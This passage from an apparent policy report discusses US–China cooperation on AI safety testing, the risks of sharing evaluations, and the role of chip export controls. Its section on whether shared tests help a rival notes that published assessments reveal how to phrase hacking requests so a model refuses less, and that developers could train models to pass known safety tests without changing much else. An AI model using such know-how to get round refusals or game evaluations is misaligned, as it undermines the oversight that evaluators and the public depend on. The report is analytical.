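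China also launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as pitched to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. That purpose is not closely related to safety testing. If the organisation took up testing, its members might adopt Chinese methods while the International Network's members developed their own. A developer selling in both groups of countries could then face two sets of safety tests for one model.

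### Would shared tests help a rival?

The case against cooperation starts from the similarity between a good test and a training tool. A hacking benchmark supplies what a developer needs to train a model to hack by reinforcement learning: tasks, a safe place to attempt them and a program that checks for success. OpenAI used hacking challenges to train gpt-oss this way when it tested the model.

Evaluators also know how to get the most out of a model, and this knowledge is useful to attackers. In one test from the joint exercise of July 2025, removing one tool made both models far less efficient. A team that learns which tools and prompts matter can make the same model much better at hacking without further training.

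Test results reveal weaknesses too. Anyone who reads CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, learns how to phrase a hacking request so that the model is less likely to refuse. A developer who knows exactly what a foreign agency tests can also train a model to pass those tests without changing much else. Finally, the country with more advanced methods gives away more than it receives, so if US evaluators are ahead, by this argument China would gain more than the US from an equal exchange.

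Each of these arguments is sound for some kinds of material but much weaker as a case against all cooperation, because so much is already public. UK AISI gives away Inspect and a large collection of tests, and CAISI published the finding about GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough chips can look for weaknesses in an open-weight model without a government's help, so secrecy between governments about these models mostly delays the people trying to fix those weaknesses.

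The knowledge evaluators need to compare results also differs from the knowledge that makes a model dangerous. Agreeing on token limits, margins of error and transcript formats helps two laboratories find out why their scores differ, but is of little use to someone breaking into a power company. The institutes in the 2024 pilot settled their disagreement over a mathematics score without having to reveal any secrets.

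*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses research areas by how far cooperation could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification (ways to check another party's claims about its AI systems) and shared protocols (agreed procedures for safety work) may be suitable areas for cooperation.

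Their criteria distinguish fairly well between the parts of a joint test that are safer to share and those that are riskier. Recomputing a sample of another laboratory's answers to check which model wrote them is a form of verification, and it teaches neither side how to hack. A rule for reporting missing answers is a protocol. A private set of working attacks does badly on all three criteria because it could train a model, it reveals which flaws a government knows about, and either partner could misuse it. Software exchanged for a joint test could also contain hidden malicious code, so each side would want to read it and run it on an isolated machine.

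RAND, an American research institute, argued in 2025 that US–China cooperation should favour non-technical topics. Officials can agree on when to send a warning without exchanging any code, and if the talks end, neither side will have given its rival new tools. But some non-technical agreements depend on technical ones. If two governments promise to report any model that passes a threshold for hacking ability, they need tests that set the threshold at the same level. Otherwise, one government could honestly believe that a model was below the threshold while the other believed it was above.

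Starting with harmless technical work would be a sensible compromise. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder even those, EconoTimes reports. For example, two institutes could run a published mathematics test on an old open-weight model and try to explain every difference in their scores. The test would measure abilities that are worthless to an attacker, and the institutes would learn whether they can work together.

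### How chips come into the dispute

Officials and commentators have given many reasons for caution, and several mention chips. The table sorts statements from 2026 by the obstacle or grievance cited.

| Who | Statement | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, May | There would be no talks if China were ahead | Competition |
| Trump, September | Reluctant to add guardrails, because he wants to preserve US leadership | Competition |
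| House Homeland Security Committee | Much of China's progress rests on abilities extracted from American models | Intellectual property |
| Bessent, 10 November | The two countries' interests will not always coincide | Conflicting interests |
| China Daily, 12 November | Washington urges cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China | Access to technology, and distrust |
| Bessent, 20 November | China is probably many years behind in building its own chip stack | Hardware, as part of the competition |

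The China Daily statement comes from an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). The state owns the newspaper, so the editorial is a good guide to official thinking, though it is not a government statement. It supports dialogue but complains about what the US refuses to sell. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, similarly warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

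Bessent's November remark is the only one in the table that mentions a separate Chinese stack. He was explaining why Chinese companies had ordered so few H200s, and he didn't connect the stack to testing. In his speech ten days earlier, he spoke of preventing a misunderstanding "between our two systems". In context, he almost certainly meant the two countries' systems broadly, not Ascend and Nvidia machines.

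Neither government appears to have officially named incompatible chips or software as an obstacle to testing models together. This is some evidence that politics is the bigger obstacle for now, but it is weak evidence that the technical problems are small, because the talks have hardly reached them. Officials haven't agreed on what a serious incident is, so they have had little reason to discuss kernels or number formats.

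Bargaining over chips can still obstruct cooperation. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and export controls among the questions the two sides need to settle, along with open-source models and China's access to American models. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. If Beijing made looser controls a condition for sharing test methods, a dispute over chips would block the exchange even if every test ran perfectly on both countries' chips and software.

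The two governments could avoid this by keeping technical exchanges on testing separate from the trade talks. That may be hard while Bessent leads for the US on both. He supports the chip restrictions and argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should help an American agency measure Chinese models if Washington might use the results to justify further restrictions.
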